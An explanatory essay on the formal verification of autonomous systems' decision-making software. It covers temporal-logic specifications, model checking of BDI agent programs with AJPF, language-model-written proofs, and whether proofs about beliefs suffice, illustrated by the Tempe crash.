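# Formal verification of autonomous decision-making software, and its limits when systems learn

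## Decision-making software and what it means to verify it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips, communication protocols and parts of aircraft. Autonomous systems are harder to verify because their software chooses what to do, sometimes in situations that no designer foresaw. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher call a system autonomous when it decides and acts without direct human intervention, and they distinguish this from mere adaptation. A legged robot that walks in a straight line, taking shorter steps on ice and lifting its feet higher on sand, is adaptive. If it can also leave the line to examine something of interest, it is autonomous. They acknowledge that the distinction is often hard to draw.

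### Sensors, control and decisions

A pilotless aircraft has three main parts. The hardware includes the engines, the control surfaces and the sensors that measure position, speed and nearby traffic. The low-level control, usually an autopilot, keeps the aircraft stable and flies it to a chosen point. The decision-maker chooses that point and makes a new choice when circumstances change. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe this architecture in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) and note that the decision-maker rarely needs to act. Once it has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there alone, and the decision-maker is needed again only for a new destination, a fault or an unexpected event.

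The parts also run at different speeds. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, put drones under the command of language models. The autopilot stabilises the vehicle hundreds of times a second, while the model issues commands on a timescale of seconds. The survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two are kept apart because reasoning about a mission may span a large area, but flight has to respond at once to whatever is close by.

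The kind of information each part receives matters most for proof. An autopilot works with speeds, heights and angles, which can take infinitely many values. A decision-maker mostly receives alerts with two values, such as whether fuel is low or whether another aircraft is approaching head-on, so the set of situations to examine is finite, if large. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore propose testing the hardware in real surroundings, analysing the control mathematically and testing it in simulation, and reserving formal verification for the decision-maker. Their proposal requires a decision-maker that can be separated from the rest of the system, which is missing when a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

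### Rules, neural networks and language models

Some decision-making software consists of rules that a programmer wrote. Agent programs, one common form, store "beliefs" (the program's record of the world, which may be wrong) and "goals", and their rules use both to choose actions. For example, a rule might make an aircraft start taxiing if the goal is to reach the runway and the beliefs include a taxi clearance. Anyone who can read the rules can find out why the aircraft moved.

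Other decision-making software learns from data. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high reward in a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, explained in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* why this disrupts ordinary practice. Designers normally derive the requirements for each component from those for the whole aircraft, and can show the link. They cannot show that link for a trained network, because it may contain thousands of weights and nobody can trace any one of them back to a requirement.

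Language-model agents are the newest type. *AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework for drones, uses the usual loop. The model receives the mission in ordinary words, together with a list of available skills, a summary of the sensor reports and a history of earlier steps. It names one skill to execute next. Conventional software validates that choice, carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *Agentic AI Networking for Heterogeneous Unmanned Aerial Systems in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives the time for one such decision as about 100 milliseconds to several seconds, compared with microseconds to milliseconds for a compact network trained by reward. Inconsistent output is a bigger obstacle to proof than slowness. Ramos Silva and Burke stress that the same request can produce different commands on different occasions.

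*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, describes the choice between rules and learning as a trade-off, because rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components typically scale better. Research on formal verification has focused more on rules. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found only 31 that dealt with a learned component, though the number of such papers has grown since 2018.

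### Specifications and what they assume

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. A specification is a requirement in a formal language, most often a temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few symbols for time. The symbol □ reads "always", meaning at this and every later moment, and ◊ reads "eventually", meaning at this or some later moment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster took three of the British Rules of the Air and translated them into such formulas. One of the rules forbids an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission. With B for "the decision-maker believes" and ⇒ for "implies", it becomes:

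□ (B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

In words: it is always the case that if the decision-maker believes the aircraft is taxiing, it believes that clearance has arrived. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The same article has an example about a satellite that must keep to a path, where ¬ means "not" and I means "intends":

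□ (B ¬onPath ⇒ ◊ I onPath)

The first formula prohibits taxiing without clearance. The second requires that whenever the satellite's decision-maker believes it is off the path, it eventually forms the intention to return. One recorded moment of taxiing without clearance disproves the first, but no finite recording can disprove the second, because the decision-maker might still form the intention after the recording stops.

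Safety properties alone make a poor specification. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that an automated air traffic controller could prevent all conflicts in the air by grounding every aircraft. They propose also requiring the system to act, for instance by granting every take-off request within a reasonable time, apart from stated exceptions.

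A proof also needs an environment model, a description of the outside world or of the inputs it can produce. For the aircraft, Fisher, Dennis and Webster built one from three simulated units: a sensor unit that raises alerts about other traffic, a navigation manager that reports on the flight path, and an aerodrome controller. What the proof shows depends on what the model assumes. If the model allows a clearance message to arrive at any moment, or never, whether or not a controller sent it, a proof of the taxi formula shows that the aircraft never taxis without *believing* it has clearance. With two added assumptions, that the radio reports a clearance only when the controller has given one and that the program's record of the aircraft's own movement is correct, the proof shows that the aircraft never taxis without clearance. This result is much more useful, but the guarantee is lost if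 the radio fails. Farrell and colleagues describe this pairing of an assumption with a guarantee as a pattern that many specifications follow.

### Testing some runs and proving something about all of them

A test runs the system once and compares what happened with what should have happened. The number of possible runs can make it impractical to test them all. A decision-maker with 20 two-valued alerts can receive 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations at any one moment. Over three successive moments there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, which would take more than 36,000 years to test at a million per second. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof covers every run that the environment model permits, including those nobody thought to test.

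Model checking reaches that result by automatic search. A small program for the taxi rule might request clearance, record it when it comes, start taxiing once the record exists, and delete the record if the controller withdraws permission. The model checker begins with the aircraft parked and without clearance. It applies every rule and every input that could come next, stores each new state, and repeats this until no new states appear. When different histories lead to the same state, the checker explores what follows only once, so the search can finish even though a list of all possible sequences would never end. The checker evaluates the formula in each state, and here it soon finds a violation in which the program requests clearance, receives it, and starts taxiing, and the controller then withdraws permission while the aircraft is still moving. The checker returns this sequence, called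 a counterexample, and the programmer can see that the withdrawal rule should also stop the aircraft. For a liveness property, the checker searches for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the good event happening.

Checking this thoroughly is difficult because every additional two-valued variable can double the number of states, and large programs easily exceed what the tools can handle. Fisher and colleagues add that the results are only as accurate as the model and the requirement supplied, and that writing these is the biggest bottleneck. Model checking is still the dominant method in the field. Azaiez and colleagues found it in 130 of their 181 papers, compared with 18 for theorem proving, with some papers using several methods.

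Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. A person, or increasingly a program, writes a proof in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant checks every step. For the taxi rule, the natural argument is induction. The formula holds at the start, because a parked aircraft is not taxiing. The proof must then show that no rule can turn a state where the formula holds into one where it fails. The rule for starting to taxi passes, since it requires a clearance. The faulty rule for withdrawal does not, and the proof gets stuck at that step. Such a proof never lists the states, so it can also cover systems with infinitely many of them, such as an airport with any number of aircraft on the ground. After changing the program, a user can replay the proof and repair only the steps that no longer work. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2020 that theorem proving demanded more experience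 than any other formal method, and that a failed proof came with no automatic counterexample. Language models are changing this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proof writing suits them unusually well, because a small trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Researchers often verify a language-model agent's output rather than the model itself. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and write π ⊨ φ when the plan satisfies a property φ, for example that authentication comes before any access to data. A plan of a dozen steps is far easier to check than the model that generated it, but the result covers only that plan, so each new plan needs its own check.

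### Verification and validation

All of this establishes whether a system matches its specification, which is what Dennis and Fisher mean by verification. They use validation to mean checking that the product meets the real need, which includes asking whether the specification was right. A system can easily match a specification that doesn't fully capture the real need, as an example from the Rules of the Air shows. The rule for head-on encounters requires each of two approaching aircraft to turn right when there is danger of collision. The formula that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified requires that whenever the decision-maker believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes the aircraft's direction is to the right. The formula omits the danger of collision and, read literally, allows no time to react, because the turn must already be under way when the belief appears.

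Fisher, Dennis and Webster's formula for traffic near an aerodrome, where turns go to the left, forbids an aircraft from going right during a navigational turn unless it has been instructed otherwise. An aircraft that meets another head-on during such a turn cannot satisfy both this formula and the one for head-on encounters. They count finding inconsistencies in the rules among the benefits of formalizing them, and it probably is one, since human pilots resolve such conflicts without writing them down.

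Translation errors are a larger worry when a machine does the translating. Dantas and colleagues report that language models produced formal planning descriptions with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases on one benchmark, although the syntax was usually valid. The proof checker that Kleppmann relies on would not catch these errors, because it accepts any valid proof, even one of the wrong requirement.

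### Before and after the system enters service

Model checking and theorem proving mostly take place at design time, before a system goes into service. Some checks take place at run time, while the system is operating. Run-time monitors, for example, check it for violations. Design-time evidence always refers to some operating domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks the system is designed for. A drone verified for open farmland leaves its operating domain when it enters a mine, even if its software hasn't changed. Farrell and colleagues warn that such a move can invalidate the earlier results.

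The software may also change. A frozen system's learned parameters stay fixed after deployment, while a continual learner's keep changing in service. The FAA calls these "learned AI" and "learning AI". It expects to assure a frozen system at design time and to repeat the work for each new version the manufacturer trains and releases. It considers this impossible for a continual learner, because nobody can qualify each version as it arises, and any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. Standards so far cover only frozen systems. ED-324, the first aviation standard for machine learning, was still a draft in November 2026, and according to Ramos Silva and Burke its first issue covers only systems that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service. EUROCAE's WG 114, the group drafting it, aims to publish on 31 December 2026.

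Language-model agents don't fit neatly into this division. The agent in *AerialClaw* retrieves experiences from earlier missions and feeds them to the model, so its behaviour can change as its memory grows, even if its weights stay fixed. By the definition above, an agent with fixed weights is frozen, and its memory is one of the inputs that an environment model has to describe.

The value of a proof about such software depends on whether verifying the decision-maker alone is enough, and whether a proof made at design time still holds after the system learns. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say explicitly that they verify choices rather than outcomes. They can show that an aircraft's decision-maker never knowingly selects a dangerous course, but the aircraft may still end up in danger because a sensor failed or a belief was false. Their article barely covered learning. Seven years later, Fisher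 and colleagues wrote that once a system learns in service, its designers can no longer be sure which behaviours it has.

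## Checking a decision program against every input it could receive

Decision-making software is easiest to verify at design time when programmers have written it as explicit rules. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for verifying such programs and tries it on a rescue robot, a formation of satellites and a car's cruise control. A model checker runs the actual program on the combinations of inputs its sensors could deliver, and checks the beliefs it forms and the actions it chooses.

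### Belief–desire–intention programs

The method applies to belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent programs. Such an agent has beliefs, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). For checking, an agent intends something when it has that goal and has selected a plan that can achieve it.

Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language in which every plan has the same form:

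`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new goal or belief. The guard lists conditions that must hold before the plan can start, and the body lists the steps to carry out. Their simplest example is a robot that searches a collapsed building, divided into grid squares, for a buried survivor. One of its plans reads:

`+!leave : {B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y)} ← +found`

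The trigger, `+!leave`, is the goal of reaching a point where the robot may leave the area. The guard requires the robot to believe that it is at some square and that there is a human in that square. If so, the robot adds the belief `found`. A second plan covers a square where it sees nobody. With the variables renamed for readability, and `~` for "not", it is:

`+!leave : {B at(here), ~B human(here), ~B area_empty, B unchecked(next)} ← +empty(here), -at(here), +at(next), move_to(next)`

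The robot marks the current square as empty, updates its belief about its own position, and then commands the motors to drive it to an unchecked square. Because the program records the new position before the motors move, this belief comes from its own command rather than a measurement. Its belief that it sees a human can only come from the sensors.

### Running the program inside a model checker

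AJPF, the model checker that Dennis and colleagues use, runs the program itself, whereas many model checkers examine a separate description that someone has to write and that may differ from the program. The interpreter for Gwendolen is written in Java, and AJPF builds on Java Pathfinder, a special version of the Java virtual machine that can save the state of a running program, follow one continuation, then return to that state and follow another.

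The analysts first read the code to find out which perceptions can reach the agent. The search robot's only relevant perception is whether it sees a human. A small stand-in for the outside world then supplies a random yes or no each time the robot checks for one. An ordinary run would follow only one answer, but the AJPF checker branches at each random choice and explores both.

Suppose the robot visits the squares of a three-by-three grid in a fixed order and reads its sensor once in each. The checker then has ten histories to follow, because the robot may first see a human in any of the nine squares or never see one. The environment model contains only a sensor that may report anything at any time, with no building or survivor. A property that holds with this sensor also holds however the real one behaves.

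### From outcomes to beliefs

An environment model as bare as this cannot support a proof about what happens in the building, so the specification has to change. The usual safety requirement is

□ ¬bad

or "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad

which they put into words as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". A liveness requirement changes in the same way, from ◊ good to ◊ B good.

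The formula and the wording differ slightly. An agent with no information about danger satisfies the wording, because it never believes that there is danger, but it fails the formula, which requires it to believe that nothing is wrong. The difference matters when a sensor stops sending data. In AJPF's own language, the belief symbol applies only to simple facts, so whoever writes the specification must either forbid a belief such as "unsafe" or, more strictly, require a belief such as "safe".

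Dennis and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Nobody can model the real world completely, so any proof about outcomes relies on assumptions. When these are buried in an executable model, the people who rely on the proof may not see them, and even the modellers may lose track of them. An agent also chooses from a finite set of options, whose effects in the world are typically infinite in number. In many of the systems they consider, engineers already trust the control system and the agent replaces a human pilot or operator, so the question is whether the agent would decide as that person should, given the same information.

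They also objected on practical grounds to the main alternative, hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton describes the whole system as a set of modes, each with equations for how quantities such as speed or fuel pressure change in that mode. To check one, a tool must calculate which values the quantities can reach in each mode. These depend on the values when the system entered that mode, so the analysis is hard to split into parts. Engineers often keep it manageable by replacing the decision-maker with a free choice among all its possible outputs, which produces false alarms about choices the real program would never make.

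There is still disagreement about whether a proof about beliefs is enough for a system that acts in the world. A second robot from the same example, which lifts rubble off the survivor, shows one difficulty. A version that concludes that the human is free once it has moved some rubble satisfies "eventually the robot believes the human is free". A more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The same property can't be proved for this version, because the report may never come. Dennis and colleagues could prove only the weaker result that once the robot believes there is a human at some position, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe the human is free.

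### The rescue robot, step by step

The first property that Dennis and colleagues checked for the search robot concerns when it may stop. With ∨ for "or":

□ (B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The second property concerns thoroughness. With ∧ for "and", and the squares numbered from (0,0) to (2,2):

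(□ ¬B human) ⇒ (◊ B at(0,0) ∧ ◊ B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◊ B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees a human, it will eventually have believed that it was in each of the nine squares. AJPF verified both properties automatically. Neither guarantees that the robot finds anyone, because a robot with a broken sensor and a jammed wheel could satisfy both.

To reach a conclusion about the survivor, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

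- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- Correct movement: at every moment and for every square, the robot believes it is in that square if and only if it is.
- A stationary human: there is one square that the human never leaves.

It follows that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning that it is in the human's square and believes that it sees the human. Suppose the robot never believed that it saw a human. By the second property, it would still at some point believe that it was in the human's square. Because its movement is correct and the human has not moved, both would really be in that square. Correct sensors would then make the robot believe that it saw the human, a contradiction. So the robot must at some point believe that it sees the human, and because its sensors are correct, the two are then in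 the same square. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine squares.

The argument needs the third premise to show that the human is still in the square when the robot arrives. Suppose the robot checks (0,0), finds it empty and moves on, and the human then crawls into (0,0) from a square the robot has not reached. The robot then checks the other eight squares, sees nobody, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked correctly, and both properties that AJPF verified still hold. The only fault is the robot's belief that (0,0) is empty, which was true when the robot formed it but is now out of date.

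A survivor under rubble probably does stay still, so the premise is reasonable for the task. The method's advantage is that the theorem states the premise, so a rescue team can judge it. Dennis and colleagues recognise that premises such as perfect sensors rarely hold, and they wanted to attach probabilities to them. Their example of such a result would assume that sensor data and actions are each correct 98% of the time, and conclude that 97% of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state.

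### How the number of states grows

The search robot was a demonstration, but the satellite software came from a separate project, and its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation, using thrusters on three axes. Each thruster had two fuel lines, so that the agent could switch to the second if the first burst. Another program turned measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into simple facts such as "this thruster is broken", and the analysts could get the list of the agent's possible inputs from that program's code.

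The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a program they called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking still exposed cases that the agent did not handle. In one, the agent received a report of a broken thruster after it had abandoned the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. The programmers added new plans for these cases. Such errors in the program appear when events happen in an unusual order, and an exhaustive search includes those orders along with the common ones.

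The search became expensive quickly. Dennis and colleagues report these results for a dual-core laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Agent and property | Failures or changes allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same | x thruster can break, but is always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | any of the three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
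| Formation leader eventually believes that four satellites are in line | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes they form a square, it later believes they form a line | change of formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Every property in the table also depends on assumptions, such as that a satellite that requests a flight plan eventually gets one. Allowing all three thrusters to fail multiplied the number of states by about 500. This growth is called state explosion, and it is severe here because AJPF runs the real program to generate each state, which takes roughly 0.15 to 1.2 seconds. Even a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more two-valued inputs in the same time, if each one doubles the work.

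The checker covers every combination of inputs, but only for the inputs that the analysts chose to include. When Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite recovers from faults in any of its thrusters, the problem became too large, so they let only the x thruster fail. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so inputs could change only when the agent acted. The proof therefore doesn't cover faults that occur while the agent is reasoning. They state both restrictions openly.

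### One agent at a time

Two agents with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combined states, but checking them separately involves only 2,000. For the two rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues therefore model checked each program alone, treating incoming messages as one more input that may or may not arrive. They proved that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, it eventually sends a message to the lifter. For the first version of the lifter, they proved that whenever it receives such a message, it eventually believes the human is free. They then assumed that every message sent arrives. Together, these imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that human is free.

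This check requires another assumption, about which radio messages an agent might receive. For the satellites, the analysts worked these out by reading the other agents' code. The results therefore exclude corrupted messages, unknown agents and any agent that lies.

The same division can link a decision-maker to a proof about physical motion. Loos and colleagues had earlier proved, with a theorem prover for moving systems called KeYmaera, that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Their formula for that distance allows for reaction time and for the braking ability of both cars. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with further aims, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left-hand lane after overtaking, as the British Highway Code requires. They then checked that these aims never override the safety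 rule. With A for "performs the action":

□ (A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

This is the stricter kind of specification, because an agent with no information about the gap may not accelerate. Similar properties held for changing lanes. AJPF also checked inputs that look absurd, including a report that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. A faulty sensor could send such a report.

The term "safe" links the two proofs. The agent's proof assumes that another component correctly calculates what is safe. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres during a half-second reaction time. If a programmer left those 15 metres out of the calculation, AJPF would still verify the agent, but the cars could collide.

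### Proofs written by language models

Theorem proving avoids state explosion, and language models have sharply reduced the specialist labour it requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, but the two projects are not equivalent because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does as well as its freedom from crashes.

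The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that call a library with generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that software automatically converted these tests into specifications. The specifications require the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Because there are too many such inputs to test one by one, Claude wrote proofs that cover all of them at once in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, which checked every step.

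The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. No human team could write that much for 123 libraries, and nobody needs to read it because the checker verifies it. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

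Like AJPF, this work checks the program that actually runs. The proofs cover compiled machine code, so a fault in the compiler cannot undermine them. The project used RISC-V, a comparatively simple family of processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that a team combining language models with expert guidance produced a proof for a complete program on x86, the more complicated design found in most PCs and servers. In Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, blockchain engineers recall spending four person-weeks in July 2025 on a smaller proof, which showed that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. They now guess that AI agents could do more than 95% of that work, but they have not repeated the proof.

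None of these programs was the decision-maker of an autonomous system. Proofs that are easy to produce should help there too, especially where model checking runs out of memory or time, but decision-makers differ from these programs in two ways that make proof harder. First, OpenNET lists what the 123 proofs leave out: programs with several threads running at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and hardware faults. Robots commonly run several threads at once and must cope with hardware faults. The second difference is in the specification. Almost every program is required not to crash, so software could generate that requirement from existing tests. But a decision-maker can run for years without crashing and still taxi without clearance, so somebody has to write the rule that forbids it.

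### What people still have to supply

As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in stating what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, say the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They praise a case in which a developer had Claude formalize some software with a few short prompts and got 16 sets of bug fixes from it, but they add that finding bugs this way does not yet establish that the code is correct. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the effort to verify a cryptographic protocol exposed a mistake in 30 pages of mathematics, a claim of a stronger form of secrecy than the protocol had. But writing the definitions and theorem statements, which people have to check by hand against the intended meaning, was harder than writing the proofs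 and was the main human bottleneck.

Sometimes a working program is the only definition of the intended behavior. The Anthropic project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof does not show that this description matches real Python, so the team tested the match by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both their interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the two agreed on 99.95% of the programs and that the differences in the rest, roughly 850, all came from known special cases.

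An autonomous system has no standard version to compare it with. For the rescue robot, a language model could probably write the program, the proof and even a first draft of the specification. It could prove the theorem by assuming that the human stays still, and the proof checker would accept the proof whether or not real survivors stay still. People who know collapsed buildings have to decide whether that assumption is realistic, which sensor faults to include, and whether "the robot believes the area is empty" is a good enough reason to stop searching.

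## Whether a proof about the decision-maker alone is enough

An aircraft or robot can fail even if its decision-maker passes every check that AJPF offers, because those checks cover beliefs and choices, while the cause of the failure may be a sensor, a motor or the weather. Researchers disagree about how to deal with this. Some verify the decision-maker in isolation and leave the other parts to other methods. Others want results about the closed loop, meaning the decision-maker together with the sensors, machinery and surroundings that its actions change and that in turn affect its inputs.

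### The case for isolation

Dennis and colleagues leave the real world out of their model because nobody can describe it completely. A coarse model of the world leaves out so much that the real system may behave quite differently. A detailed model mixes random events with continuously changing quantities, which makes it very hard to analyse.

The analysts write their assumptions about the world, such as the premise that a buried survivor stays still, as separate logical statements. If rescuers learn that survivors often crawl, the analysts can withdraw that premise and see which conclusions depended on it, without running the model checker again.

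Dennis and colleagues hold the software that replaces a human pilot to the same standard as the pilot. If an altimeter sticks, and a pilot in cloud trusts it and flies into a hillside, an investigator who finds that the pilot responded properly to the readings will look for the fault in the altimeter. Explicit beliefs and goals help an investigator apply this standard to software, because after an accident or a near miss the program can report what information it had and what it was trying to achieve.

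The comparison supports less than it seems to, because licensing authorities test a pilot's eyesight as well as judgement. A pilot who looks out of the window may notice that the altimeter must be wrong, whereas a program that receives "terrain ahead: no" as a two-valued alert often has nothing to compare it with. A system that replaces the pilot has to perceive as well as decide, and a proof about the decision-maker covers only the deciding.

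### The case for including the rest

In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016) set out to verify the decision process together with the rest of the agent. They cite the work of Dennis and colleagues, which first appeared in 2014, as an example of verifying the decision process in isolation. Their own example is a drone that searches an arena for objects, picks them up and carries them to a deposit site. It may drop an object on the way, run low on battery, or develop an internal fault that forces an emergency landing.

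PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state as well as whether it can. The calculation needs figures for the time and battery charge that an action uses, and Hoffmann and colleagues took these from small simulations of single actions, such as positioning the drone above an object. The decision rule was to continue the search while the battery charge was above a threshold and otherwise return to base. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had about 116 million states. PRISM built it in eight minutes and needed 5 to 14 minutes to check a property, whereas 10,000 simulated missions would have taken more than two weeks.

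The drone completed its mission with a probability between 0.68 and 0.76, a range that comes from rounding times up or down to whole numbers. It missed some of the objects with a probability of 0.18 to 0.26, and made an emergency landing with a probability of about 0.06. The decision rule works correctly in all of these runs. A proof about the rule alone would establish that the drone always turns back when it believes its battery is low, but it would not show that a quarter to a third of missions fail.

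This kind of result has the weakness that Dennis and colleagues warn about. The figure of 0.76 depends on the simulated times and battery use, the assumed chance of finding an object in each square, and much else that a reader can't tell from the number. Hoffmann and colleagues still hoped to prove a formal link between their simulations and the abstract model, which would let them apply the model's results to the actual drone.

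The philosopher James Fetzer made an older and more radical objection that would also count against isolated proofs. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. Deduction can settle what an algorithm does, but a program runs on a physical machine, and people can learn what that machine will do only from experience, which leaves some uncertainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". On this view, even if AJPF verifies that the software obeys the rule against taxiing without clearance, a stray particle can still flip a bit in memory and set the aircraft moving.

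A post on the System Safety mailing list, titled *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", anything satisfies it, and a one-step proof shows that a real program on real hardware is correct, so verification is possible. The example is trivial, and it leaves open whether anyone can verify a physical machine against a useful specification. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is also unpersuaded by Fetzer, and alludes to the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in describing the physical world. Engineers use equations to work out whether a bridge will stand, although a bridge, like a computer, is not a mathematical object.

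Fetzer seems right that a proof about a program applies to the physical machine only on the assumption that the hardware executes the program as the hardware's designers describe. The proof can still be useful, because some assumptions have far better support than others. An ordinary processor executes billions of instructions between errors, while a camera and the software that interprets its pictures may be wrong several times a minute. The assumption that the system perceives its surroundings correctly therefore deserves much more concern.

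### The missing premise

Dennis gives a very small example in a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, *Verifying autonomous systems*. A vehicle has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. Its sensors supply one alert for each, so a model checker has only four cases to explore. If the programmer has given the path rule priority, the checker finds that the vehicle follows the path into the obstacle when both alerts arrive. Dennis reports that mistakes like this, where several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds.

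Once the priorities are right, the checker can prove that the vehicle brakes whenever it believes there is an obstacle. With A for "performs the action", as before:

□ (B obstacle ⇒ A brake)

Passengers and pedestrians care about a different formula, without the B:

□ (obstacle ⇒ A brake)

To get from one to the other, somebody has to add a premise:

□ (obstacle ⇒ B obstacle)

In words, the premise is that whenever there is an obstacle, the decision-maker believes there is one. This depends on the sensors and the software that interprets them, so examining the decision-maker cannot establish it. A further premise, that braking stops the vehicle in time, depends on the brakes, the road and the speed.

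Other requirements, such as the rule against taxiing without clearance, need the converse premise, that if the decision-maker believes something, it must be true. It is hard to satisfy both premises at once. A sensor that always reports an obstacle never misses one, but the car never moves. Making a sensor less prone to false alarms usually makes it more likely to miss something.

Suppose a car's perception misses one obstacle in 1,000, independently in each encounter. Over 10,000 encounters, it would miss about ten obstacles on average, and the chance of it missing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a miss rate of about one in a million. The proof about the decision-maker remains valid, but it does not cover encounters in which the decision-maker lacks the belief that an obstacle is present.

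The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is optimistic. Misses are likely to cluster, for example when the sun is low or the lens is dirty, and then a second or third look at the same obstacle helps much less than calculated.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed from the car's records how its software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

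| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
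| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car detected her in good time and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The trouble came from assumptions in the design. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each reclassification left the woman with no history of movement. The software treated unknown objects as stationary, predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, for more than four seconds, every prediction placed her outside the car's lane.

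That was enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It needed a little over 40 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

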